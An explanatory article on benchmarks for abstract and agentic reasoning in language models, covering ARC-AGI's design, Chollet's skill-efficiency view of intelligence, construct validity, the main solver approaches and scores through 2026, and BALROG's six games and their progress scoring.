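# Benchmarks for agentic and abstract reasoning in language models

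## What these benchmarks test and why they were built

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Most well-known benchmarks consist of written questions in subjects like mathematics or science. A smaller group either asks the model to find the rule behind a few solved examples or has it play a game turn by turn. The main ones are the ARC-AGI series, abstract puzzles and games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation maintains, and the suite of six existing games introduced in *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024).

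The people who built these tests thought that written questions missed something. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. For example, a model that does well on mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. That credit may be undeserved if the model met very similar problems in training, or if it can answer questions about a task but cannot do the task.

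### Answering and acting

In a text-based evaluation, the model reads a written question and gives one answer. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was asked about eating rotten food in NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, it correctly said that this was very dangerous. But when Paglieri and colleagues had the same model play NetHack, it often died from eating rotten food. They call this a "knowing-doing gap". GPT-4o is old by now, so the finding is a poor guide to how current models behave, but it shows why someone would build a test in which the model has to play.

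Such a test needs an environment: a program, such as a game, that shows the model a state, accepts an action and returns the next state. The simplest game in BALROG is BabyAI, a small two-dimensional grid with an errand such as "go to the blue ball, then pick up the grey key". An opening prompt explains the rules and lists the available actions. The model then goes round a loop:

1. It observes. The environment describes the current state in words, for instance that there is a wall five steps ahead and another two steps to the left.
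2. It reasons about what to do, given the errand and what has happened so far.
3. It acts, by writing out one action from the list.
4. It receives the next state, and starts again.

If the model writes an action that does not exist, BALROG's software reports the error to the model, plays a default move such as doing nothing, and logs the error. A BabyAI episode scores 100 if the model completes the errand and 0 if it doesn't. The errand takes on the order of ten turns, while a full game of NetHack takes ten thousand to a hundred thousand. This length matters because each action changes the situation the model faces next. Unlike a wrong answer on a written quiz, which doesn't affect later questions, a wrong move can ruin the rest of the game.

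The software that runs this loop is called the harness. It gives the model observations, memory and tools, and passes the model's actions to the environment. The model and harness together make up the agent, and strictly speaking, the score belongs to the agent.

### Chollet's case against practised skill

ARC-AGI goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper by François Chollet, then at Google. He complained that AI researchers kept measuring progress by skill at particular tasks, usually board games and video games, and that this had taught them little about intelligence.

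Chollet's main historical example was chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought a machine would need planning, perception and several kinds of learning to play it well, since human players use all of these. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through moves, and neither the program nor the know-how behind it transferred to much besides similar board games. Chollet argues that people had applied to machines an inference that works only for humans. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using some general ability to learn, so the skill is good evidence of that ability in a person, but a machine can acquire the skill in other ways.

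Chollet describes two ways developers can raise a system's skill at a task. They can build in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or supply enormous amounts of practice, which he calls experience. With enough of either, they can reach any level of skill they like. He illustrates this with a lookup table, a program that stores a vast number of game situations, each with a good move attached. When it meets a new situation, it finds the nearest stored one and copies its move. Given unlimited data, the program could play any video game well, although it has almost no capacity to deal with anything unlike what it has stored. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, seemed to Chollet to be a real case of the same thing. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players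 had found strategies that beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The full definition measures this efficiency over a given range of tasks and accounts for the system's priors, its experience, and the difficulty of generalization, meaning roughly how far the new situations lie from what came before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

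Chollet formalizes this as an exchange between a task and an "intelligent system". The task generates a situation, and the system produces a "skill program" to respond to it. A scoring function returns a score and feedback, which the system uses to update itself and produce a new skill program. After enough rounds, training stops and the last skill program must respond to new situations on its own. Skill is a property of that frozen program, while intelligence is a property of the system that produced it, judged by how little knowledge and practice the system needed. Language models fit this scheme a little awkwardly. A trained model is frozen like a skill program, but it also acts as the intelligent system when it works out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle on the spot. ARC-AGI is of interest mainly as a test of this second role.

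The tasks therefore have to be new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the developers can solve the problem themselves and put the solution in the program, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY, which solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. This is why some ARC-AGI tasks are secret.

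Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence, only a useful one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient skill acquisition, but grants that such efficiency is hard to deny as one manifestation of it. That weaker claim seems enough to justify building the benchmark, but it does not justify treating a score on it as a measure of intelligence as a whole.

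Chollet also concedes that skill at a task is a good measure when that task is all one wants done, and this matters more in practice than his other concession. A company that needs working software may not care how much training a model needed to learn to program. His objection applies when a system will meet situations that nobody planned for, so its relevance to real work depends on how often such situations arise.

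### Core knowledge

To compare how efficiently people and machines learn, one has to know what each of them starts with. Chollet's answer was to use only tasks that rest on core knowledge, a small stock of basic notions that, according to a theory in developmental psychology, humans have from birth or nearly so and share with many other animals. There are four groups:

- **Objects.** Things hold together as they move, do not pop in and out of existence, and affect each other only by contact.
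- **Agents.** Some things have goals and act to reach them. If one dot follows another around a screen, people readily see a chase.
- **Number.** Small quantities can be compared, added, subtracted and put in order.
- **Geometry.** This covers distance, orientation, and being inside or outside something.

The list excludes anything people learn later, including language, arrows, and concepts like "cat". The newest version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses a slightly different list, with basic physics as its own entry, and applies it strictly. Its games contain no letters, digits, or pictures of keys or flowers, and they don't use green to mean "go".

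Chollet admitted that psychologists had not settled exactly which notions are innate. He also stipulated that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. This is a more awkward problem for language models, because a model trained on a large share of the internet has far more than four groups of basic notions to draw on. The designers argue that the extra knowledge should not help, because every puzzle is unique and none depends on facts about the world. This argument holds as long as the model has not practised on many similar puzzles, but the *ARC-AGI-3* report concedes that by 2026 leading models probably had.

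### Abstract reasoning and agentic reasoning

Abstract reasoning here means inferring a general rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Suppose a model sees two pairs of coloured grids. In the first pair, a blue L-shape on the left half of the grid reappears as a mirror image on the right half. In the second, the same happens to a red hook. The model then gets a grid with a green zigzag on the left and has to fill in the rest. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have this form, though they are usually much harder.

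Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a model taking ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 receives the whole task and returns an answer grid, with no agent harness or added tools. These two versions are therefore text-based in form and belong with written-question benchmarks rather than agentic ones, although they require different skills from a science quiz.

ARC-AGI-3 removes the example pairs. The model sees a grid and has a handful of possible actions, and the prompt tells it little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning. The *ARC-AGI-3* report names four things a player must be able to do: explore to get information it isn't given, build a model of the game that is good enough to predict what an action will lead to, work out what to aim for, and plan a route to that goal, changing the plan when something unexpected happens.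 Only the model-building carries over from the earlier puzzles, and the other three abilities separate agentic from abstract reasoning.

There is some evidence that models can improve at abstract reasoning without improving as much at agentic tasks. In March 2026, leading models were making rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, but all of them scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games people could solve the first time they saw them. Part of that gap may be due to the scoring, which heavily penalizes wasted moves, and to the foundation's very plain harness, so the low scores can't be taken as a clean measure of missing agentic ability.

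"Agentic" also means different things in different benchmarks. BALROG gives players the rules at the start, so they have much less to discover than players of ARC-AGI-3. Paglieri and colleagues classify all six of their games as requiring navigation and exploration, but only three (Baba Is AI, MiniHack and NetHack) as requiring long-term planning or working out how the game world behaves. A model could do well on the other three games and still be poor at much of what "agent" suggests.

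### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Intelligence and personality traits can't be observed directly, so anyone who designs a test for one has to argue that the score reflects the trait. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its score measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language-model benchmarks and divides it into several more specific forms of validity. Three checks cover most of what is needed here.

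Content validity is how well a test's tasks sample the ability it is meant to measure. A test of agentic reasoning that always states the goal leaves out one part of that ability, finding a goal, however hard the test is otherwise.

A benchmark's scores should agree with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and not simply follow measures of something else (discriminant validity). For example, a model that excels at ARC-AGI-3 should also do well on unfamiliar games from other designers. If its score depended on how many similar games it had trained on, the benchmark would be measuring practice.

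The most important practical check on a benchmark is whether its scores predict performance outside the test, which is a form of criterion validity. Intelligence tests for people are justified partly by evidence of this kind, such as how well they predict success at school, and Chollet wanted AI benchmarks to meet the same standard, ideally with statistics. The *ARC-AGI-3* report offers looser evidence for the earlier versions. It credits ARC-AGI-1 with detecting the arrival, in late 2024, of models that reason at length before answering, and links progress on ARC-AGI-2 to the coding agents that followed. The timing fits, but a match between a few scores and a few product launches is weak evidence, particularly from the organisation that runs the benchmark, and it does not show whether a model that scores higher than another will also do better work.

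By December 2026, leading systems had reached very high scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 70.3% with another. ARC Prize had already said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it did not regard near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general intelligence. The debate has therefore shifted to what high scores on these tests show about a model.

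## Grid puzzles with a hidden rule

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 has a few example pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and one or more test inputs. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the test inputs. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the task files represent as the digits 0 to 9.

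An answer counts only if it matches the correct grid exactly, so one wrong cell out of several hundred is a failure. The solver currently gets two attempts per test input, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), down from three in Chollet's original rules. The solver also has to work out the size of the output, which has the same shape as the input in only about 70% of pairs in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026). Guessing is hopeless because even a solver that knows the output is 10 by 10 faces 10<sup>100</sup> ways to fill it in.

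Some tasks have several test inputs, and a solver that gets one of two right earns half the credit for that task. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

### A worked puzzle

Here is a small invented puzzle in digits, with 0 as the background:

```
Example 1
2 2 0 0 0        2 2 0 0 0
2 2 0 3 0   ->   2 2 0 0 0
0 0 0 3 0        0 0 0 0 0

Example 2
4 4 0 6 0        0 0 0 6 0
0 0 0 6 0   ->   0 0 0 6 0
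0 0 0 6 0        0 0 0 6 0

Test
0 7 0 0 5
0 7 0 5 5   ->   ?
0 0 0 0 5
```

Example 1 fits at least two rules. The block of 2s stays and the 3s disappear, which could be because the block is the larger shape or because it is on the left. In Example 2 the larger shape is on the right and it stays, so "keep the left-hand shape" must be wrong. "Keep the larger shape" fits both examples. On the test grid, this rule removes the 7s and leaves the 5s where they are.

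The two examples fit more than one rule. "Delete every 3 and every 4" also fits both, and it would leave the test grid unchanged. Few people would consider that rule, because they see shapes of different sizes before they see a list of colours to delete. A task therefore has one right answer only for solvers that find the same rules natural as its author did, so the designers need to assume core knowledge.

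Nguyen and Trinh had to deal with this ambiguity automatically when they generated 95,993 practice puzzles by computer. They accepted a puzzle only if each of its closest competing rules (up to eight) gave a wrong output on at least two of its six pairs. They also tried 12 crude strategies on every puzzle, such as swapping one colour for another or copying an example's output, and rejected any puzzle that one of these solved.

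### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format and harder rules. Case and Danger note in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the designers removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, and that a typical puzzle now combines two or more rules.

The puzzle above could become an ARC-AGI-2 task in several ways. Its rule might have steps in sequence, such as deleting the smaller shape, sliding the larger one to the right-hand edge, then giving it the deleted shape's colour. The rule might instead depend on context, so that the shape slides right in a grid with a red border and down in a grid with a blue one. Or some cells might work as symbols, with the number of grey cells in a corner setting how many copies of the shape to draw. Sequences are especially hard for a solver that tries possible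 rules one by one. With 100 possible operations, there are 100 one-step rules but a million three-step ones.

The designers also tested ARC-AGI-2 on far more people. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks; they scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited over 400 untrained members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, people take about 5 minutes on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger cite a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt, which is compatible with that average if some people took much longer.

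ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans. This figure applies to the whole panel of human testers, after the designers dropped the tasks the panel couldn't solve. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and a task could still qualify if eight out of ten failed it. A model can therefore match a typical person with a score below 100%.

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test outside companies' models through those companies' interfaces, so its tasks could leak. The private set is for the yearly competition, in which entries run on the organisers' machines without internet access.

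### Scores since 2020

Solvers have changed considerably since 2020, and each successful approach has shown something about what the puzzles require. The table lists the main milestones. Its rows use different task sets, so the drop between 2024 and 2025 is due to harder puzzles rather than weaker solvers.

| Date | System | Approach | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first Kaggle contest | Program search | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% |
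| 2024 | The ARChitects | Test-time training | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | Long reasoning | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% |
| November 2025 | NVARC | Test-time training | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Refinement loop | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen ("Fields Model") | Offline competition entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

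### Program search

A program-search solver starts with a library of grid operations that its developers wrote, such as "rotate", "keep the largest shape" or "fill enclosed areas". It combines them into short programs, runs each program on the example inputs, and keeps those that reproduce every example output. On the worked puzzle, "keep the leftmost shape" would pass Example 1 but fail Example 2, while "keep the largest shape" would pass both. The solver then runs a surviving program on the test input.

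This method won the 2020 contest, which drew 913 teams on the data-science platform Kaggle, and it remained dominant for three more years. A program that had learned nothing could solve about a fifth of the secret tasks. Its developers had guessed which operations the tasks would need, and the program tried combinations of them. Keeping the tasks secret did not prevent this, because it hid only the particular rules. The developers knew that every rule would come from the same small stock of basic notions, so they could write those into the library in advance.

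Program search can still solve some ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Case and Danger's AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network, looks for the program that describes the examples most compactly. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. It is hard to tell how much the search contributed to that score, because NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% on its own in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied with a standard deviation of about two points.

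### Test-time training

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, normally stay fixed once training ends. In test-time training, the solver adjusts them again for each puzzle. A typical version works like this:

1. The solver makes many variants of the puzzle by rotating, mirroring or recolouring all of its grids in the same way.
2. It hides the output of one example and trains the model to predict it from the others, then repeats this with other examples and variants.
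3. The adjusted model generates several candidate answers for the test input.
4. The solver ranks the candidates by how probable the model finds them when it looks at the puzzle in different orientations and colours, and submits the top two.

The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that language models that do not adapt at test time, including the latest as of March 2026, have always done poorly on ARC-AGI-1. The success of test-time training therefore supports the designers' claim that the puzzles require some learning on the spot. But these systems were also trained heavily beforehand. NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million samples derived from real and synthetic puzzles, and under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that much experience makes the resulting skill less impressive.

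Training on more puzzles does not always help, though. Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's model further on 1,920 real ARC tasks, which raised its average score on the semi-private set from 28.96% to 31.72%. None of the versions also trained on their computer-generated puzzles scored higher. Those puzzles had much larger grids than the real ones, and the output had the same shape as the input in only about 10% of pairs. These differences from the real tasks may explain the result.

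Some researchers have dropped the language model. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, is a network with only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The variant in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) raised these scores to 50.0% and 8.3%.

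These small networks need more help than they appear to. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) cites an analysis of the Tiny Recursive Model by Roye-Azar and colleagues, which found that about ten points of the model's score depended on running it on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, and that its accuracy fell to zero without a label identifying the task. Still, a network that has never processed a sentence can solve half of ARC-AGI-1, so a score of 50% there should not be treated as a sign of general intelligence. Small networks did worse on ARC-AGI-2 at first, but Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

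### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On a grid puzzle, they propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. This is a kind of program search in ordinary language that doesn't need a prewritten library of operations.

In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 per task, then raised its estimate to about $200.

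How long a model reasons can matter as much as which model it is. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 task solved by both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer. Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) and Deep Think used 138,000, so much of the extra reasoning was unnecessary on that task. Longer reasoning helps more on harder puzzles. *Continual-ARC* (2026) cites ARC Prize's results for the Chinese model Kimi K3, which solved 16 of 100 ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks at low reasoning effort, 45 at high effort and 55 at maximum.

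A score for "Kimi K3" therefore means little without the effort setting. The pattern also counts against the idea that the model has memorised the answers, since it would hardly need more time to produce a memorised answer. It could still have been trained on so many similar puzzles that it recognises common kinds of rule.

### Refinement loops

Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the central theme of 2025. In this loop, a solver proposes a solution, gets feedback on it, and revises it until it fits. Their use of the term also covers test-time training and long reasoning, but the new development was software that runs such a loop around a commercial model.

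Jeremy Berman's 2024 solver, for example, prompted a model to write many Python programs, scored them by how well they reproduced the examples, and had the model revise the best ones over several generations. It scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $29 per task. His 2025 version evolved instructions in plain English instead of code, and with a stronger model it scored 79.6% at $8.42 per task. On ARC-AGI-2, a loop from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task.

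Moghe and Chin examined which part of such a loop accounts for its gains. They used DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, with its built-in reasoning switched off. On its own, the model solved 15.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. It solved 57.5% when five copies described the pattern in the examples in words and another copy turned the descriptions into a Python program and tested it. Letting the programming copy request new descriptions when its program failed raised the score to 67.25%, at $0.62 per task.

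In the 57.5% version, picking the candidate programs that best fitted the examples achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice would have. Showing the model its failed outputs so that it could repair the program added less than a point. The system's main limitation was that it lacked a correct idea of the rule, which is why fresh descriptions helped. This is encouraging for ARC-AGI's construct validity, because having the right idea about a rule is close to what the designers wanted to test. However, the tasks were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

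All these loops rely on the examples coming with their answers, which lets a solver check any number of guesses without using up an attempt. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI can reliably automate work only where some such check exists and the model has enough knowledge of the field. A company that wants help with a vague customer request has no comparable way to check a draft. Even on ARC-AGI the check is imperfect, because a program can reproduce every example and still fail the test, as "delete every 3 and every 4" showed.

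### Offline coding agents

Each competition entry gets twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics cards, without internet access, to solve 240 tasks (the semi-private and private sets together). ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the allowance at $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, far less than Poetiq spent.

Nguyen and Trinh calculated that Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized reasoning model, can write about 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test inputs. That is enough for one long attempt at every input but not for two. To use the tokens efficiently, they capped the model's thinking, started a first attempt at every input before any second one, and had the model write a program after each answer as a second opinion that used few tokens. Together with some fine-tuning, these changes raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%, slightly above the 42.4% that ARC Prize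 had measured for the unmodified model with no time limit. Their best result, 56.67%, came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a tool for checking programs.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on that same larger model under the same limits. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks during the competition. Several agents work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. To fit everything onto the four cards, Frieder removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at very low numerical precision. One of the submissions also used weights trained with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

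The paper attributes the score to many small choices rather than any single one. The 30-point gap between two entries that run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the same hardware is more striking than either score, and it means that neither score can be treated as the model's definitive ability on ARC-AGI-2.

### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The research company Tufa Labs came second, and four teams passed 85%, the threshold no one had reached in 2024 or 2025.

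The private set has only 120 tasks, so a score around 91% has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, far smaller than the 67-point rise. Extra computing power at test time can't explain the rise either, since the 2025 winner also had four L4 cards and twelve hours. The gain must have come from better open models and better software around them. Leaked answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the private tasks had never been sent to an outside company's model.

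Commercial models can't enter the competition because it runs offline, so ARC Prize tests them separately on the semi-private tasks. These models had come close to the threshold much earlier, with Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scoring 84.6% in February 2026. Together, the two sets of results leave ARC-AGI-2 little room to distinguish the best systems. ARC Prize had already planned for this, and its pre-launch rules in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* made 2026 the benchmark's last year as an official contest.

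In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching 85% was mainly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap would take fundamentally new ideas. They were right about the 85%. Their view of efficiency now looks less accurate if efficiency means money, since the winning entries ran on a budget of cents per task. It may still be correct in Chollet's original sense, because language models bring far more knowledge and practice to the puzzles than a person does.

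### Raven's matrices

Psychologists have used similar puzzles since the 1930s. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a person sees a pattern of figures, often three rows of three, with the last one missing, and picks the figure that completes it from six or eight options. As in ARC-AGI, the person has to infer a rule from a few instances, and the puzzles require no language.

Raven's tests reuse their rules, whereas every ARC-AGI task is supposed to have its own. Carpenter, Just and Shell found in 1990 that five types of rule covered nearly all the problems in the advanced version of Raven's. Having so few is no great problem when people take the test once without preparation, but a machine can be trained on all five. AI researchers have generated tens of thousands of Raven-style problems for training, and these mostly measure how well a system has learned a fixed family of rules.

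Multiple choice creates a second weakness. A random guess among eight options is right one time in eight. Worse, Sheng Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that systems could do well on RAVEN, a popular machine-generated set, without looking at the matrix. Each wrong option differed from the right answer in one feature, so the right answer was the option that had most in common with the others. ARC-AGI avoids this by making the solver draw the answer.

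### What the grids leave out

In both Raven's tests and the ARC-AGI grids, the solver gets all the evidence at the start. Someone working on the puzzle above might wonder what happens when both shapes are the same size, but has no way to find out. A scientist or programmer would run a test, and much of their skill lies in knowing which test to run. Coding agents can run programs while they work on a grid, but this only checks their guesses against examples they already have.

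The solver also has a fixed goal, which is to find the rule and draw the grid. ARC Prize says the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems when someone else has already gathered the relevant information.

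## Test suites built from existing games

In most games, players have to gather information for themselves. Researchers who want to test language models on this often use an existing game, since it comes with a working environment, a goal and plenty of human play for comparison. The drawback is that guides to well-known games are probably in the models' training data.

BALROG is the main example of a test suite built from existing games. Paglieri and colleagues chose games that generate new levels each time, so a model is unlikely to see the same level twice and can't rely on memorizing it. A model may know from its training what a staircase does in NetHack, but it has to explore each new level to find one.

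### The six games

The table lists BALROG's games roughly from easiest to hardest. The turn counts and human times are the designers' own rough estimates.

| Game | Turns to finish | Time for a person to master | Score for one episode | Best text-only average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | about 10 | seconds | 0 or 100 | 77.60% (GPT-4o) |
| TextWorld | about 100 | minutes | share of subtasks done | 42.06% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
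| Crafter | about 1,000 | hours | share of 22 achievements | 33.10% (GPT-4o) |
| Baba Is AI | about 100 | hours | 0 or 100 | 43.90% (Llama 3.2 90B) |
| MiniHack | about 100 | hours | 0 or 100 | 15.00% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| NetHack | 10,000 to 100,000 | years | based on human chances of winning | 1.57% (o1-preview) |

BabyAI tests whether a model can follow an instruction and navigate a few rooms. It has five kinds of task, involving doors, keys, balls and boxes. The better 2024 models completed most of them but had trouble putting one object next to another.

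TextWorld describes its rooms in prose, and the player types commands such as "cook potato with oven". BALROG uses three TextWorld games. In Treasure Hunter, the player searches 20 rooms with locked doors and closed containers. In the Cooking Game, the player prepares a meal with up to five ingredients and loses by frying something that should have been grilled. In Coin Collector, the player looks for a coin in a house with 40 rooms, and the shortest route to it is 20 steps. These games mainly require methodical exploration: keeping track of the rooms already searched and going to new ones.

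Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials and makes tools while finding food, water and time to sleep. Its achievements range from collecting wood to collecting a diamond, and later ones build on earlier ones. Making an iron pickaxe, for example, requires wood, coal and iron, as well as a nearby table and furnace. Paglieri and colleagues consider Crafter a test of resource management and credit assignment (working out which earlier actions led to a later success or failure).

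In Baba Is AI, the rules of the game are word blocks on the board that the player can push. In one puzzle, a wall stands between the player and a door. The player has to push a word out of the sentence "wall is stop", which makes the wall passable, then line up the words "door is win" and walk to the door. This requires planning and a willingness to treat the rules as changeable. The benchmark has 40 such puzzles.

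MiniHack consists of small levels made with NetHack's software. Some are mazes, or corridors with monsters in them. In the Boxoban levels, the player pushes four boulders onto four fountains, and a boulder pushed into a corner can't be moved again. The Quest levels require several steps in the right order. The player must find an item for crossing a river of lava, such as a wand of cold or a ring of levitation, and later kill a powerful monster with a wand of death.

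NetHack combines all of these demands in one very long game. The player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface. Death is permanent, so a single mistake can end the game after thousands of good moves.

### From game state to action

A game like NetHack stores its state as codes for the symbols on the screen and numbers for the character's health, position and so on. BALROG turns these into sentences with a program called a language wrapper. Other researchers had already written wrappers for most of the games. For Baba Is AI, Paglieri and colleagues wrote their own, which lists the rules in force and then the position of each object relative to the player, for instance "key 1 step to the right and 2 steps down". In MiniHack and NetHack, the model also gets a map drawn in keyboard characters.

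The model receives all this as a chat. The recent observations follow the opening prompt as user messages, with the model's own past actions as its replies. The model's next reply, such as "far east", becomes a command for the game. An invalid reply triggers the default move, and wasting a turn this way can be dangerous next to a monster.

Some of the difficulty comes from the interface. When a model playing NetHack chooses to eat, it must then enter the single letter that identifies the item in its inventory list. A long message stops halfway until the model enters "more". The prompt explains these conventions, but a model that handles them badly loses points for reasons that have little to do with planning or exploration.

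By default, the model gets only its last 16 observations. For NetHack, the software also drops old inventories and health figures from these, because the text would otherwise grow too long. The short memory may explain some failures that Paglieri and colleagues attribute to the models. In Coin Collector, the agents wandered aimlessly and went back to rooms they had already searched. But the shortest route to the coin takes 20 steps, so even a perfect player would lose its earliest observations before reaching the coin. The agents also had nowhere to draw a map, as a person would.

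BALROG's leaderboard accepts new models run with the standard prompts and new ways of prompting existing models. Teams may also change the length of the history. The 2024 tests used the standard prompts and gave the models no example games to learn from, partly because of cost. A record of one human NetHack game can exceed 700,000 tokens.

### Scoring partial progress

BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack use all-or-nothing scoring, which is informative because their tasks are short, at least when a model gets many attempts. The other three games, NetHack, Crafter and TextWorld, give partial credit. If only wins counted in NetHack, every 2024 model would have scored zero, and the scores couldn't show which models were improving. A Crafter player that collects 11 of the 22 achievements scores 50, and a TextWorld player's score depends on how many of the steps toward the goal it has completed.

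NetHack was harder to score. The game keeps its own points total, but that is a poor guide to progress, since players can win with a few hundred thousand points or with several million. Paglieri and colleagues instead took a large dataset of games that people had played. For each dungeon level, they calculated how likely a player who got that far was to go on and win. They did the same for each experience level, a number that rises as the character grows stronger. If *d* is the deepest dungeon level an agent reaches and *e* is its highest experience level, its score is

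progress = 100 × max( P(human wins | reached *d*), P(human wins | reached *e*) )

with the starting level fixed at 0 and a completed game at 100. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of people who reached dungeon level 6 went on to win, and 3% of those who reached experience level 8. An agent that died after reaching both would score 3.

A score of 20 therefore means that about one in five people who got that far went on to win. It doesn't measure how much of the game the agent has completed or the agent's own chance of winning. People who reach the deep levels have usually built up a strong character first, whereas an agent could hurry down the stairs with a weak one and earn the same score shortly before dying.

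### The average and what it hides

Paglieri and colleagues run each task between 5 and 25 times with different random seeds, which produce different levels. They average the results within each game and then across the six games, giving each game equal weight. BALROG's leaderboard lists the result as "% Progress".

GPT-4o's text-only results from 2024 show how this works. Its BabyAI score of 77.60 comes from completing 97 of 125 errands, and the other five scores were 39.31 on TextWorld, 33.10 on Crafter, 33.66 on Baba Is AI, 10.00 on MiniHack and 0.37 on NetHack:

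(77.60 + 39.31 + 33.10 + 33.66 + 10.00 + 0.37) / 6 = 194.04 / 6 = 32.34

If a new version of the model scored 20 on NetHack and the same as before on everything else, its average would rise by about 3.3 points, to 35.6. The average would rise by the same amount if the BabyAI score went from 77.6 to 97.2 and the NetHack score didn't change. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has made real progress in a game that takes people years to master or has stopped failing at simple tasks that people learn in seconds.

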